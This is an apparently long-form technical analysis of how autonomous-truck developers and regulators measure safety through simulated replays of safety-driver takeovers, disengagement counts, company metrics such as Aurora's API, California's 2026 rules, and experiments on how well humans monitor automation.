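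According to Schwall and colleagues, other road users broke a rule or drove badly in nearly all 47 events, including the eight most severe. The descriptions support this in most cases, such as those involving a wrong-way driver at night and a tractor-trailer that failed to stop at a stop sign. But a driver who isn't at fault can still drive worse than a good human would. In four of the simulated collisions, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn when another car tried to pass it on the right, a hazard truckers learn early to watch for. The operator took over each time, but in the replays the software made the turn and collided.

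More than 99.9% of the replayed disengagements ended without simulated contact. At least 27 did lead to contact, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements in all, or at least one about every 225 miles, and most of them must have been routine.

The software in the study dates from 2019, and the cars were Chrysler minivans. No truck developer seems to have published a comparable tally, so nobody outside the companies knows how often a safety driver on an interstate prevents a crash.

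### Google's one in five

An older claim, that about one in five takeovers prevented a collision, sounds much worse. It comes from the first disengagement report that Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The report covered the 14 months to November 2015 and listed 69 occasions on which drivers had taken over for safety. In simulations without the takeover, 13 of them ended in contact.

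The two rates, one in five and fewer than one in a thousand, are compatible because the studies used different denominators. Google counted only the 69 takeovers it judged necessary for safe operation, the kind California asked companies to report. Schwall and colleagues divided by all disengagements, including routine ones.

Simulated contacts are better measured per mile. Google's cars drove 424,331 autonomous miles in that first period, with one simulated contact about every 33,000 miles. The Phoenix study had one about every 210,000 miles. The software very likely improved a great deal in between, but the streets and the simulator changed too, so the sixfold difference is only a rough guide to that improvement.

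The next filing, Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016), describes the same kind of replay, with thousands of variations on each event that slightly change the vehicles' timing, speed and angle. Waymo used the results to decide which takeovers had safety significance. The main text no longer gives the number of simulated contacts, so readers could not tell whether the rate had fallen from one in five.

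### A truck 90 meters from an obstacle

For a heavy truck, the result of a replay can depend on a single assumption about the brakes. Suppose a truck is traveling at 29 meters per second (about 65 mph) when the safety driver takes over, 90 meters from a stationary obstacle. In the replay, the ADS detects the obstacle and brakes immediately. A vehicle with speed *v* and constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*).

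If the simulated truck brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 84 meters, with 6 meters to spare, and the engineers conclude that the takeover was unnecessary. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 105 meters and hits the obstacle at 11 meters per second, about 25 mph. The log and the software are the same in both cases. A heavier load, worn brakes or a damp road could account for the difference in braking.

The result depends just as much on when braking starts. Even at 5 m/s², a 0.2-second delay uses up the spare 6 meters, and a truck's air brakes take a fraction of a second to build up pressure.

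To estimate how hard the truck could have braked, engineers can look up the weight of the load, and the takeover itself may help. If the safety driver braked hard and the truck slowed at 4.3 m/s², the truck could manage at least that much on that road with that trailer. If the driver braked gently or steered around the obstacle, engineers can learn little from the log about how hard the truck could have braked.

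Engineers can also run the replay many times with different assumptions and report a probability. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) does this to judge whether a skilled human could have avoided a crash. It estimates the probability of a collision as the share of runs that end in one. To decide whether that probability is above one half, it uses between seven and 100 runs. Seven is a sensible minimum because, if the odds were even, seven collisions in a row would happen less than 1% of the time.

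In the truck example, the break-even deceleration is about 4.7 m/s². If every value between 4 and 5 m/s² is equally likely, about 67% of the runs end in a collision. If the range is 4.5 to 5.5 m/s², only about 17% do. A probability reflects the uncertainty better than a yes or no, but engineers still have to justify the range they chose.

All of this assumes that the truck brakes in a straight line. If the ADS swerves, the simulator also has to work out whether the trailer swings out or rolls over. *nuTruck* (2026), a benchmark for planning software for electric trucks, includes a model of truck dynamics that tracks rollover risk. In a test on 124 clips, the model's results stayed close to those of TruckSim, a commercial simulator, over 15-second runs. Because the comparison was with another simulator, a real trailer on a wet curve might still behave differently.

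Developers also have less public data for trucks than for cars. *Parking Assistance for Trailer-Truck Transport Vehicles Using Sensor Fusion and Motion Planning* (2026) notes that most public driving datasets come from passenger vehicles. The paper's simulated truck sometimes jackknifed while parking, but it was moving at low speed and partly in reverse, when a trailer is hardest to control.

### What the other drivers would have done

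In the example from the first section, the safety driver braked and the car on the entry ramp merged. If the truck had kept its speed, the motorist might have accelerated ahead of it, dropped in behind it, or done neither because they were looking at a phone.

In 2020, Waymo's models of other drivers gave one response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues chose this for simplicity, and they acknowledge that it can produce errors in both directions. The real driver might have reacted better than the model and avoided a simulated collision, or might have been too distracted to avoid a collision that the simulation missed.

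The method still seems to allow one of these errors. Waymo uses the reaction model only if paths overlap on the first pass, so the model can turn a collision into a miss, but a replay with no overlap stays unchanged. Suppose the safety driver brakes and sounds the horn, and a merging motorist backs off. In the replay nobody sounds the horn, but the motorist still backs off because the simulation repeats the motorist's recorded movements. The paths never overlap, so the engineers record the takeover as unnecessary.

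Simulated road users may also be too good at avoiding each other. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), a competition to simulate road users realistically, many entrants included components that minimize collisions. The organizers suspected that this was because collisions were scarce in the driving data or because their own scoring was limited.

### Replays that run too long

A replay is most trustworthy in its first second or so, when it is reasonable to assume that other road users would have done what they did in the recording. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) limits its analysis to that period because drivers need about a second to perceive something and respond.

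A truck braking from 29 meters per second at 5 m/s² takes 5.8 seconds to stop, which gives everyone nearby time to react. Small errors in the simulation also grow over time. If the simulator has the deceleration wrong by 0.5 m/s², the truck's simulated position is off by 25 centimeters after one second and by 4 meters after four, which could easily be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

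Many developers now also want to replay events with world models, programs that learn from driving recordings to generate video of what would come next. Zhang and colleagues argue that engineers often use these models in a way that answers the wrong question. The engineers typically give the model the footage from before the decision and a new path for the car, and the model generates a plausible future. In one example, another car emerged from a side street just after that footage ended. The model left it out because it had no information about it.

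To find out what would have happened in this particular event, the model also needs the footage from afterwards. In their notation, *H* is the shared history, *a*′ is the alternative action and *F*⁺ is what the camera recorded next. The usual method samples from *p*(*Y* | *H*, *a*′), which allows any future that fits the history and the new action. Answering the question about the takeover requires *p*(*Y*ₐ′ | *H*, *F*⁺), the future under the new action given what the camera recorded after the actual one. Engineers have *F*⁺ because the log keeps running after a takeover, so they know that a car was on the ramp and when it reached the highway.

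Nobody can check such a prediction against reality, because each event happens only once. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a simulator, where they could run the same world twice with different actions. Two world models failed to match the known outcomes when they had only the history, but came much closer when the researchers carried over what the camera had seen afterwards.

Safety drivers resolve most conflicts before anyone gets hurt, which creates a further problem for world models. The drivers' logs nearly always end safely, so a model trained on them learns that dangerous situations end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests this with 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Given a frame from between half a second and two seconds before impact, two existing models often generated a future without the crash. A model that the researchers trained on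 accident videos as well as ordinary driving predicted the crashes better.

A developer who used one of the two older models to replay takeovers could dismiss some as unnecessary when they had prevented a crash. Adding crash footage to the training data evidently helps, but the study's footage came from ordinary dashcams, and crash footage from the cab of a heavy truck at highway speed is presumably harder to find.

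Longer runs are also harder to complete. In *WM-Cov* (2026), 304 of 360 requested world-model simulations ran in full, and both driving programs tested completed fewer runs at 7.5 seconds than at 5. These counts don't show whether the completed simulations were accurate.

### The developer as judge

The company that built the ADS also owns the log, writes the simulator and chooses the assumptions. In the 90-meter example, an engineer who believes the truck brakes at 5 m/s² will close the report, while one who believes it brakes at 4 m/s² will escalate it. Both can be honest, but a company close to its launch date has an incentive to favor the higher figure.

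Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in guidance on safety arguments for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, list personal bias among the doubts assessors should raise. They suggest building a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the safety claim. When a team replays a takeover in simulation, a second engineer could look for plausible assumptions under which the truck would have crashed. The team would then have to rule those out before calling the takeover unnecessary.

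Developers have taken several precautions. Waymo replayed the 2019 takeovers with the software that was running at the time. Its newest version would probably have scored better, but engineers had used those same takeovers to improve it, so the result would have overstated its performance. Waymo also assumed that the wrong-way driver was impaired or exhausted and would not have reacted. In that replay, the Waymo car stopped completely, and the other car still hit it at 29 mph.

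Some of Waymo's assumptions would be less cautious for a truck. It estimated severity from the first impact only, because in 99% of police-reported crashes between vehicles in its area, and 95% of fatal ones, any later impact was no worse. Those crashes were on city streets. If a truck jackknifes across an interstate after clipping a car, the worst impact may well come from the traffic behind it.

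Aurora uses test tracks to base its simulations on real data. A track is a good place to test braking, because staff can load a trailer to a known weight, wet the road and measure the stopping distance. But they cannot reproduce the behavior of an ordinary motorist who does not know a test is under way.

Engineers could also test a simulator on stretches where nobody took over. They would start a replay at a random moment, let it run for five seconds and compare the result with the log of what the truck actually did. These tests would take little extra work, but stretches without takeovers are mostly easy. A simulator could pass thousands of these tests and still mispredict what a truck would do as it closed on an obstacle.

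Waymo describes its replays as informative but not definitive, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects basing a decision to go driverless entirely on simulation or entirely on real driving.

### Danger without a takeover

Waymo's tally began with real contacts and disengagements. A dangerous moment that led to neither had no way into it.

Suppose the truck moves into the left lane without detecting a car coming up fast from behind. The motorist brakes hard and misses the trailer by a few feet. The safety driver is watching a lane closure ahead and never sees the car. The log shows a smooth lane change with no takeover, so no one replays it. If the motorist had braked slightly later, there would have been a serious crash. The truck will still change lanes this way when the company removes the safety driver.

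An automatic alert for a vehicle braking hard behind the truck might catch this case, but only if the ADS had detected the car. Aurora also simulates past fatal crashes, which covers dangers that human drivers have already encountered but not faults that only the ADS has.

A company could find more of these moments by replaying a random sample of uneventful miles in simulation, making the other drivers a little slower to react each time. If a lane change ends in a collision when the driver behind brakes half a second later, the engineers have found a fault that no one in the cab noticed.

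## What counts of takeovers measure

Only the developer has the driving log needed to replay a takeover, so outsiders have mostly had to count takeovers instead. California collected these counts every year from 2015 to 2025, and people often used them to rank the companies. But a company's count can fall even if its software hasn't improved.

### California's disengagement reports

Every company that tested self-driving vehicles in California had to report its autonomous miles and disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year. According to *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (Urmson, 2020), a disengagement occurred when the system switched itself off after a failure, or when the vehicle operator took over "to ensure safe operation".

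That wording left much to the company's judgment, because a driver who brakes for a merging car often cannot know whether safe operation required braking. Google read the wording narrowly in its first filing, which reported 69 takeovers. But according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules that have now replaced the old ones, companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, even a routine or precautionary one. If the department and the companies read the requirement so differently, two companies may well have done so too.

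The choice of what to count can greatly change the result. Counting every kind of disengagement, Waymo's cars around Phoenix disengaged at least once every 225 miles or so in 2019. In its California filing for 2025, Waymo reported one every 19,234 miles. Six years of work on the software must explain part of that gap. A narrower count probably explains much of the rest, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

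The 2025 figure comes from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), a press release by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog comparing Waymo with two other developers of self-driving cars. Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement and Nuro 646. The group concluded that Nuro "was unable to go 700 miles without human intervention", but an average doesn't show that. If Nuro's disengagements came at random, about a third of its 700-mile stretches would have had none.

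Zoox's first place is based on only 20 disengagements. With so few, the uncertainty from chance alone means its underlying average could be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. The ranking also doesn't account for which streets each company drove on or what it told its drivers about when to take over.

Comparing Nuro's own results across years is more informative. Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, it would have had about 77 disengagements over its 2025 mileage, but it had 244, so luck alone doesn't explain the increase. The software could have been the cause, but Nuro was also preparing for a robotaxi service with Uber, and harder streets, a new vehicle or a more cautious takeover policy could each have raised the number.

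None of these counts cover heavy trucks. The old rules barred vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more from testing, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Even Aurora's California figures must therefore come from lighter vehicles.

### A rate that Aurora did not try to lower

In its filings, Aurora reported 11.5 disengagements per 1,000 autonomous miles for 2018 and 10.6 for 2019. Urmson, the company's chief executive, wrote that the two rates were similar "by design".

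Aurora did most of its testing in simulation and used the road mainly to collect particular kinds of data in increasingly complex places. In a typical mile in 2019, its vehicles met about three times as many other vehicles as in 2018 and nearly ten times as many pedestrians. Once the software can handle a street, a company that tests this way has little reason to keep driving there, so it moves on to a street that the software still handles poorly. The disengagement rate can then stay level for years while the software improves. Aurora could have reported a lower rate by testing on an empty highway.

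This argument is convenient for Aurora, which had to report a disengagement about every 94 miles, but it is sound. It also limits what Aurora can claim, because the same flat rate could have come from software that had barely improved and drivers who had grown more tolerant of it. To rule that out, Aurora would need other evidence, such as the old and new software's results on the same simulated tests.

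The drop from 11.5 to 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles means very little in any case. Aurora drove 39,729 miles in California in 2019, 26,300 of them manually. The remaining 13,400 or so produced about 142 disengagements. A count of that size varies by about 12 from chance alone, or 0.9 per 1,000 miles, which is as large as the drop.

### What the driver contributes to the count

A takeover count measures the software and the safety driver together. Suppose a truck's ADS fails dangerously 20 times over some distance. The safety driver catches 18 of these failures and also takes over 82 times when the ADS would have coped without help. Months later, the same software covers the same distance on the same route. The driver now trusts it more and takes over less readily, so the count can fall below 100 even though the software has not changed.

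| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures | 20 | 20 |
| Failures the driver catches | 18 | 16 |
| Failures the driver misses | 2 | 4 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 82 | 24 |
| Takeovers counted | 100 | 40 |

The count of takeovers has fallen by 60%, although the software is as dangerous as before. The public is worse off, because the driver now misses twice as many failures. Some of those failures will cause no harm because another motorist brakes or the next lane is empty.

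The count also understates improvement. If engineers halved the dangerous failures from 20 to 10 and the driver behaved as in the earlier period, the driver would catch 9 of them and still take over unnecessarily 82 times. The count would then fall by only 9%, from 100 to 91.

The number of takeovers is *N* = *cF* + *U*, where *F* is the number of dangerous failures, *c* is the share the driver catches and *U* is the number of unnecessary takeovers. The company wants to know *F*, but a published count gives only *N*. Triage and simulation can help engineers estimate *U*, and subtracting it from *N* leaves *cF*, the number of failures the driver caught. To calculate *F*, they still need *c*, which they can't learn from the takeovers because those don't include the failures the driver missed.

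To estimate *c*, the share of dangerous failures the driver catches, engineers need a second way of finding failures. Suppose they run automatic checks that ignore whether anyone took over. In the earlier period, the checks find 10 dangerous failures, 9 of which the driver had caught. That suggests the driver catches about 90%, so the 18 caught failures imply about 20 in all. In the later period, the checks again find 10, but the driver had caught only 8. At that 80% rate, the 16 caught failures also imply about 20 in all, which indicates that the software failed about as often as before and the driver caught a smaller share of the failures.

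Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method works only if the driver and the checks miss failures independently, which is doubtful here. Both will tend to find the obvious failures, and both may miss a car that the ADS never detected and the driver never saw in the mirror. The true number of failures would then be higher than the estimate.

### What California asks for now

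On 28 April 2026, California adopted new regulations that allow heavy self-driving trucks and drop the disengagement reports. The state's DMV said the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

The California DMV's regulations (*Order to Adopt*) require a truck developer to complete at least 500,000 autonomous miles with a test driver aboard before it can apply to test without one. At least 100,000 of those miles must be in California, within the conditions where the driverless trucks will run. The other 400,000 may come from other states. On Kodiak's 225-mile route between Fresno and Los Angeles, the 100,000 California miles would take about 445 one-way trips, even if the ADS drove every mile.

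California's rules require 50,000 test miles with a safety driver for cars and 500,000 for trucks, then the same distance again without a driver. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) puts the total for a truck at 1,000,000 miles before commercial deployment, 200,000 of them in California. The California Teamsters have promised to challenge the rules in court. According to Sidley, no other state requires a set number of test miles for a permit.

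A truck developer that wants to add a new type of road, a new area or different hours to its driverless permit also needs at least 250,000 miles of driving with a test driver, of which up to 200,000 may come from elsewhere. This makes some sense, since driving well on a dry valley highway by day is little evidence that a truck can handle a mountain pass at night.

The California DMV requires a minimum number of miles for a driverless testing permit but does not cap the number of failures. A developer could meet the mileage requirement with takeovers every few miles. The department would then have to judge the safety case and test data, and it can refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk.

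Instead of disengagements, developers must report every month on what the regulations call "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures". These are malfunctions of the automated driving system (ADS) or another part of the vehicle that prevent the ADS from driving reliably. Whenever a test driver takes over in response to such a failure, the company must report the time, the location and the cause in plain language. It must do so even if its simulations predict that there would have been no crash without the takeover.

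Companies had pressed for this change, arguing that the old reports buried the important events among routine ones. In the worked example, a perfectly accurate company would now leave out the unnecessary takeovers and report 18 failures in the earlier period and 16 in the later one. These figures are much better than 100 and 40, but the software would still appear to have improved by 11%, because failures that the driver misses are still not counted.

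The new count also depends more on the company's triage. The definition includes degraded performance, so the takeover for the barrels should count. But if the triage team had wrongly blamed the display, the company might have concluded in good faith that the ADS was working and reported nothing. Under the old rules, as the DMV read them, the takeover would have counted whatever its cause.

Hard braking is easier to measure objectively. Developers must report whenever the ADS brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher. They also report what the ADS identified as the reason for braking, and one option is "no recognized object". An event counts even if nobody takes over, so this report can include failures that a trusting driver let pass.

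The braking threshold for a reportable event is the same for cars and trucks, so a loaded truck that can brake at no more than 4.3 m/s² will never reach it, even if it stops a few inches behind a car. Braking by the safety driver does not count either, so the hard stop for the barrels would not be reported.

These reports may nonetheless give outsiders their first official figures on truck takeovers. Out-of-state miles count toward the 500,000 only if the developer also reports the system failures, collisions and braking events from that testing. A company that has driven mostly in Texas would have to report those events to California to count its Texas miles. How much the public will see is uncertain, because companies can redact what they consider confidential business information. The monthly reports on failures, braking and mileage become mandatory 120 days after the regulations take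 effect.

### Aurora's measure of support

Truck developers have chosen their own measures for investors. Aurora's Autonomy Performance Indicator, or API, is the best documented of them. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) defines it as a percentage of the "commercially-representative" miles driven in a quarter on the company's launch route, between Dallas and Houston. The miles that count in the truck's favor are:

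- miles that did not require support from a vehicle operator in the truck or from other people on site;
- miles the truck drove in autonomy with remote input from Aurora's staff;
- miles where the truck did receive support, but where Aurora determined, through internal analysis including simulation, that the ADS had not required it.

Aurora's API mainly reflects cost. Aurora says it penalizes on-site support because that will be the most expensive kind. A flat tire lowers the API because someone has to go out and change it, even if the ADS handled the blowout perfectly. A takeover that prevented a fatal crash also lowers it, perhaps by fewer miles. A truck that repeatedly needs advice from remote staff can still score 100%.

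By the end of 2023, the API across all miles had reached 99%. Because the API is calculated over miles, it can be this high even when many loads need help. Suppose trucks carry 100 loads over 200 miles each, for a total of 20,000 miles. If 20 of those loads need help for 10 miles each, the API is still 99%, although one load in five could not have arrived without a person.

Aurora evidently saw the problem and then turned to a stricter measure, the share of loads with an API of 100%. It expected this share to reach about 90% by the launch of its driverless trucks. The results for the last two quarters before the launch depend on which loads are included. The figures for early 2025 come from Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

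| Quarter | Loads included | Loads with 100% API |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | All | 79% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | All except the first two weeks | 88% |
| First quarter of 2025 | All software releases | 88% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Launch release only | 95% |

Across all software releases, the share rose from 79% in the earlier quarter to 88% in the later one. Without the earlier quarter's two bad weeks, it was 88% in both. The higher figures for each quarter, 88% and 95%, are not comparable because the 95% covers only loads that ran on the software meant for the launch, while the 88% covers all releases.

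Aurora blamed a software issue for those two weeks and fixed it quickly. The letter does not give a figure for the two weeks alone, but if the loads were spread evenly over the 13 weeks of the quarter, that one issue would have cut the share of loads with an API of 100%, meaning they needed no on-site help, from nearly 90% to about 30%.

A measure of how well the repaired software drove can fairly leave out those weeks, but a measure of how often new releases go badly wrong should include them. A bad release mostly means more takeovers when a safety driver is aboard, but without one it may leave several trucks stopped on the shoulder or cause a crash. Aurora published both figures and explained the difference, which is more than most developers do.

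The 95% for the launch release is the right figure for judging that release, and it exceeded Aurora's target. But about one load in 20 still needed somebody on site, and the letter does not break these loads down by cause. If most involved flat tires and similar mechanical trouble, we can learn little from them about the danger of removing the driver, but even a few takeovers to avoid a collision would matter far more than the other 95% of loads.

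### Completeness and coverage

Aurora based the launch on both the API and its safety case for the route. It tracked progress on the safety case with the Autonomy Readiness Measure (ARM), "a weighted measure of completeness across all claims of the ...". The ARM was 97% at the end of October 2024 and 99% at the end of January 2025. It reached 100% in April, when Aurora closed the remaining claims about software and the vehicle, and regular driverless runs began on 27 April.

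The ARM measures how much of the argument Aurora has completed, not the chance of a crash, so a score of 99% doesn't mean the truck was 99% safe. The last 1% could have been a formality or a claim about the brakes. Outsiders can't tell which, because the letters don't include the weights or the open claims. Even at 100%, the safety case may include risks that Aurora's board has accepted.

PlusAI uses a simpler measure, the share of the route that its ADS covered, which was about 92% in the early results. On a 300-mile trip, a person would drive the remaining 24 miles. The safety driver might drive them on local streets at either end, which would be routine and easy to plan for. Or the driver might take over 24 times on the interstate, for a mile each time, because the ADS kept failing to handle merging traffic. Both trips would score 92%. Coverage is useful to a customer who wants to know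 how much of the driving the ADS does, but it gives almost no information about why a person did the rest.

Since the launch, Aurora has opened its shareholder letters with driverless mileage instead. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports more than 100,000 driverless miles and no collisions attributed to the ADS, and its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports 250,000 miles. Aurora also still runs supervised tests. Its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that it recently began testing driving through weigh stations and refueling at truck stops under supervision. The trucks will presumably need more help there than on the highway. If Aurora combined both kinds of driving in one figure, it would fall because the company had started testing something new.

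### Where counts still help

A takeover count can still help a company compare two releases of its own software if little else changes. The trucks should run the same route at similar hours, in similar weather and with similar loads, and the drivers should follow the same takeover policy. The company should also rotate its drivers between the releases, because otherwise one nervous driver could raise the count for only one of them.

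Even then, the company needs many takeovers to compare two releases. Suppose the old release has 100 in 10,000 miles and the new one has 80 over the same distance. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. If the new release has 70, the chance drops to about one in 50. These figures assume that takeovers happen independently, but one badly mapped work zone might cause a dozen in a week, so a careful engineer would want a larger gap.

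Ideally, drivers would not know which release they were supervising, since people who expect an improvement may give the truck more leeway. But the crew briefings tell them, and drivers need those briefings for safety. The company can partly make up for this by checking takeover counts against measures that don't depend on the driver, such as how often the ADS brakes hard.

A large, sudden change is easier to interpret because engineers don't need a precise estimate of the failure rate to see that something has gone wrong. Aurora's two bad weeks in late 2024 showed up clearly in its API for a single route, and the figure recovered as soon as the company fixed the software.

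Engineers can also use counts to decide where to look. Suppose 12 of a fleet's 40 takeovers in a month happened at the same entry ramp, with six different drivers at the wheel. Any one of the takeovers might have been unnecessary, but if six professional drivers independently lost confidence at the same place, the truck is probably doing something odd there, such as braking too late. The engineers can compare the 12 logs with logs from the same ramp when nobody took over.

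California's new reports should make this kind of search possible across a whole fleet. The coordinates must have four decimal places, which locates an event to within about 11 meters, precise enough to tell one ramp from the next. If a developer's trucks keep braking hard for "no recognized object" under the same overpass, the engineers have a fault to fix, even if no safety driver has taken over there.

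## Experiments on how well people monitor automation

Engineers could learn far more from takeover counts if they knew what share of dangerous failures the safety driver catches. Usually the driver has to notice the failure unaided. Zhang (2021), in *Cause-and-Effect Analysis on Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement with NLP Deep Transfer Learning*, analyzed about 14,000 disengagement reports that companies filed in California between 2014 and 2020. Test drivers started more than 80% of the disengagements, so they were mostly acting on their own judgment rather than at the system's request.

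No published experiment seems to have measured how often professional safety drivers in trucks miss automation failures. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, such as how quickly truckers react to an alarm and how motorists respond when a car suddenly steers wrong.

### Truckers on a test track

In *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020) reported the closest experiment for trucks. They put 27 professional truck drivers in an automated Mercedes-Benz Actros on an oval test track in Germany and analyzed the results of 20 of them. The truck drove itself at 90 km/h (56 mph) along the straights, among other vehicles. While it did, the drivers could play a geography quiz on a tablet, though some ignored it.

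At the end of each straight, a yellow icon and a ten-second countdown signaled the driver to take over for the bend. At other moments, a red icon and a continuous tone signaled the driver to take over at once. In the most critical version, the truck also swerved, as if the automation had malfunctioned.

The drivers reacted to the swerve in 0.81 seconds on average, and every first reaction in the experiment came within 2.4 seconds. A reaction meant pressing a pedal by more than 5% or applying a small but definite force to the steering wheel. At 65 mph, a truck travels 77 feet in 0.81 seconds and 229 feet in 2.4 seconds. These times agree with an earlier simulator study by Lotz's group, in which truck drivers began 99.7% of 755 takeovers within 2.82 seconds.

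The experiment used truckers in a real truck. A tone told them when to act, whereas no tone sounds when a row of barrels is missing from the software's list of objects. The automated stretches were also only 4 km long, so the truck drove itself for at most 160 seconds before the driver had something to do. Lotz and colleagues were confident that nobody got tired from inactivity, and they present their take-over times as what to expect under "optimal take-over conditions".

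The conditions were in one respect harder than a safety driver's, because someone playing a quiz has to look up and find the wheel, while a safety driver is already watching the road with hands on or near the wheel. So 0.81 seconds is a fair estimate of how long an alert professional takes to start reacting to an obvious cue. We can infer little from it about how long the same person would take to notice a failure without a cue, three hours into a night run.

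### Motorists in simulators

Ordinary motorists have been slower in experiments. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 people in a car simulator needed an average of 3.12 seconds to take over, nearly four times as long as the truckers took to react to the swerve. Professional experience may explain some of the gap, but the car experiment included situations that were not urgent, and people react faster in urgent ones. Lotz and colleagues knew of no study that had compared car and truck drivers directly.

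*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study of 32 people, is more useful for judging silent failures. The participants supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed. When the automation reached its limits on a bend, all of them ended up in the oncoming lane. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel.

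A safety driver with both hands just under the wheel would save some of that time. Whether that would be enough depends on how sharply the vehicle leaves its lane, so the result does not mean a professional crew would always fail.

In the same study, the car also braked hard for no reason. Pressing the accelerator would have overridden the braking, but 25 of the 32 participants didn't manage it, even though the researchers had given half the group information like that in a car's manual. Safety drivers get much better preparation, but the result is still a good reason to have them practice each way of disengaging the system until they can do it without thinking. Reading about it evidently doesn't help much when there is only half a second to act.

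### Hours with little to do

All of these people knew they were in an experiment and could expect something to happen soon, whereas a safety driver may wait days for a dangerous failure. Even trained people find it hard to concentrate on boring tasks, a finding that Philip Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* dates to about 1950. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, writes that a supervisor who has tuned out can easily take tens of seconds to understand what is happening on the road again. If he is right, attentive and inattentive supervisors differ much more than truckers and motorists do.

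Koopman writes mainly about consumer cars, but he points out that a Level 2 car with a driver and a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver are hard to tell apart in practice.

*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports an experiment that used EEG to record drivers' brain activity on a test track. Fatigue and mental underload (having too little to occupy the mind) were more pronounced under Level 3 automation. Unlike a safety driver, though, a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away from the road. An earlier experiment cited in the paper found that automated driving reduced perceived workload, but that monitoring the automation imposed a higher cognitive load than driving by hand. Safety drivers may therefore feel that the job is easy even while it tires them.

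*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) lists the main causes of poor alertness as passive fatigue, distraction, over-reliance on automation and long driving times. A company can ban phones and shorten shifts, but passive fatigue and over-reliance are harder to reduce because both come from software that works well for hours.

### Safety drivers who supervised people

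Hardly anyone has published data on what safety drivers catch in real traffic. One exception is Vay, a company whose employees drive cars remotely using camera images sent over the mobile network. While a new remote driver trains, a safety driver sits in the car and can override the trainee with the pedals or steering wheel.

Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied 25 trainees who drove 14,292 km (about 8,900 miles) in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. Hans works for Vay. The safety drivers made 183 relevant interventions, in which the trainee had reacted badly or not at all, an average of one every 78 km or every three and a half hours. Typical reasons were braking late for a sign, failing to stop for a light that had turned red, and drifting out of the lane.

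Most of these errors were minor. In 104 of the 183 interventions, the trainee would otherwise have committed a minor violation or forced other road users to react, though not with an emergency maneuver. Only two interventions involved a significant chance of damaging the car. The trainees drove for about 648 hours, so the safety drivers faced a situation that serious about once every 320 hours. Safety drivers who correct small mistakes every shift may therefore get very little practice with dangerous ones.

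The study shows that safety drivers can catch everyday errors in city traffic over many months. It can't show what share of failures they caught, because Hans and Adamy counted only the errors the drivers corrected.

The safety drivers in the Vay cars were also supervising humans. A driving instructor can often sense that a learner is about to brake late for a stop sign, because the mistake is familiar. An ADS may appear to drive perfectly and then make a mistake that no sober human would, such as driving straight at a row of orange barrels. The Vay cars stayed on dry streets in daylight with speed limits of up to 35 mph, which gave the safety drivers more time to react than a trucker has on an interstate.

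Hans and Adamy also counted instances of harsh braking, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone stepping in. They found 558 in a separate 2,644 km of driving, some of it with nobody in the car, or about one every 5 km. Harsh braking is common enough to show trends that interventions are too rare to reveal. But braking harshly for a red light suggests clumsy driving without proving that a crash was close.

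Interventions fell steeply over the trainees' first 400 km of experience and then leveled off, so safety drivers who sat with experienced trainees had less to correct. The study did not test whether those safety drivers had become slower to react.

### Why better software is harder to supervise

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the test vehicle and its supervisor as a single system. The public is endangered when the software fails and the supervisor doesn't deal with the failure properly, so the rate of dangerous failures depends on both. Koopman worries that as the software improves and fails less often, the supervisor will expect fewer failures and miss a larger share of them.

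In the notation of the last section, the supervisor catches a share *c* of the *F* dangerous failures and misses *F*(1 − *c*). The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these catch rates.

| Miles between dangerous failures | Share caught | Failures in 100,000 miles | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

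The software in the bottom row is a hundred times better than in the top row, but other people on the road are no safer during testing. In the middle row, they are in more danger than in the top row. Koopman calls this middle range a valley of degraded supervision, where the software fails often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep the supervisor alert. With much better software than in the bottom row, the danger falls because even a supervisor who misses half of the failures misses very few.

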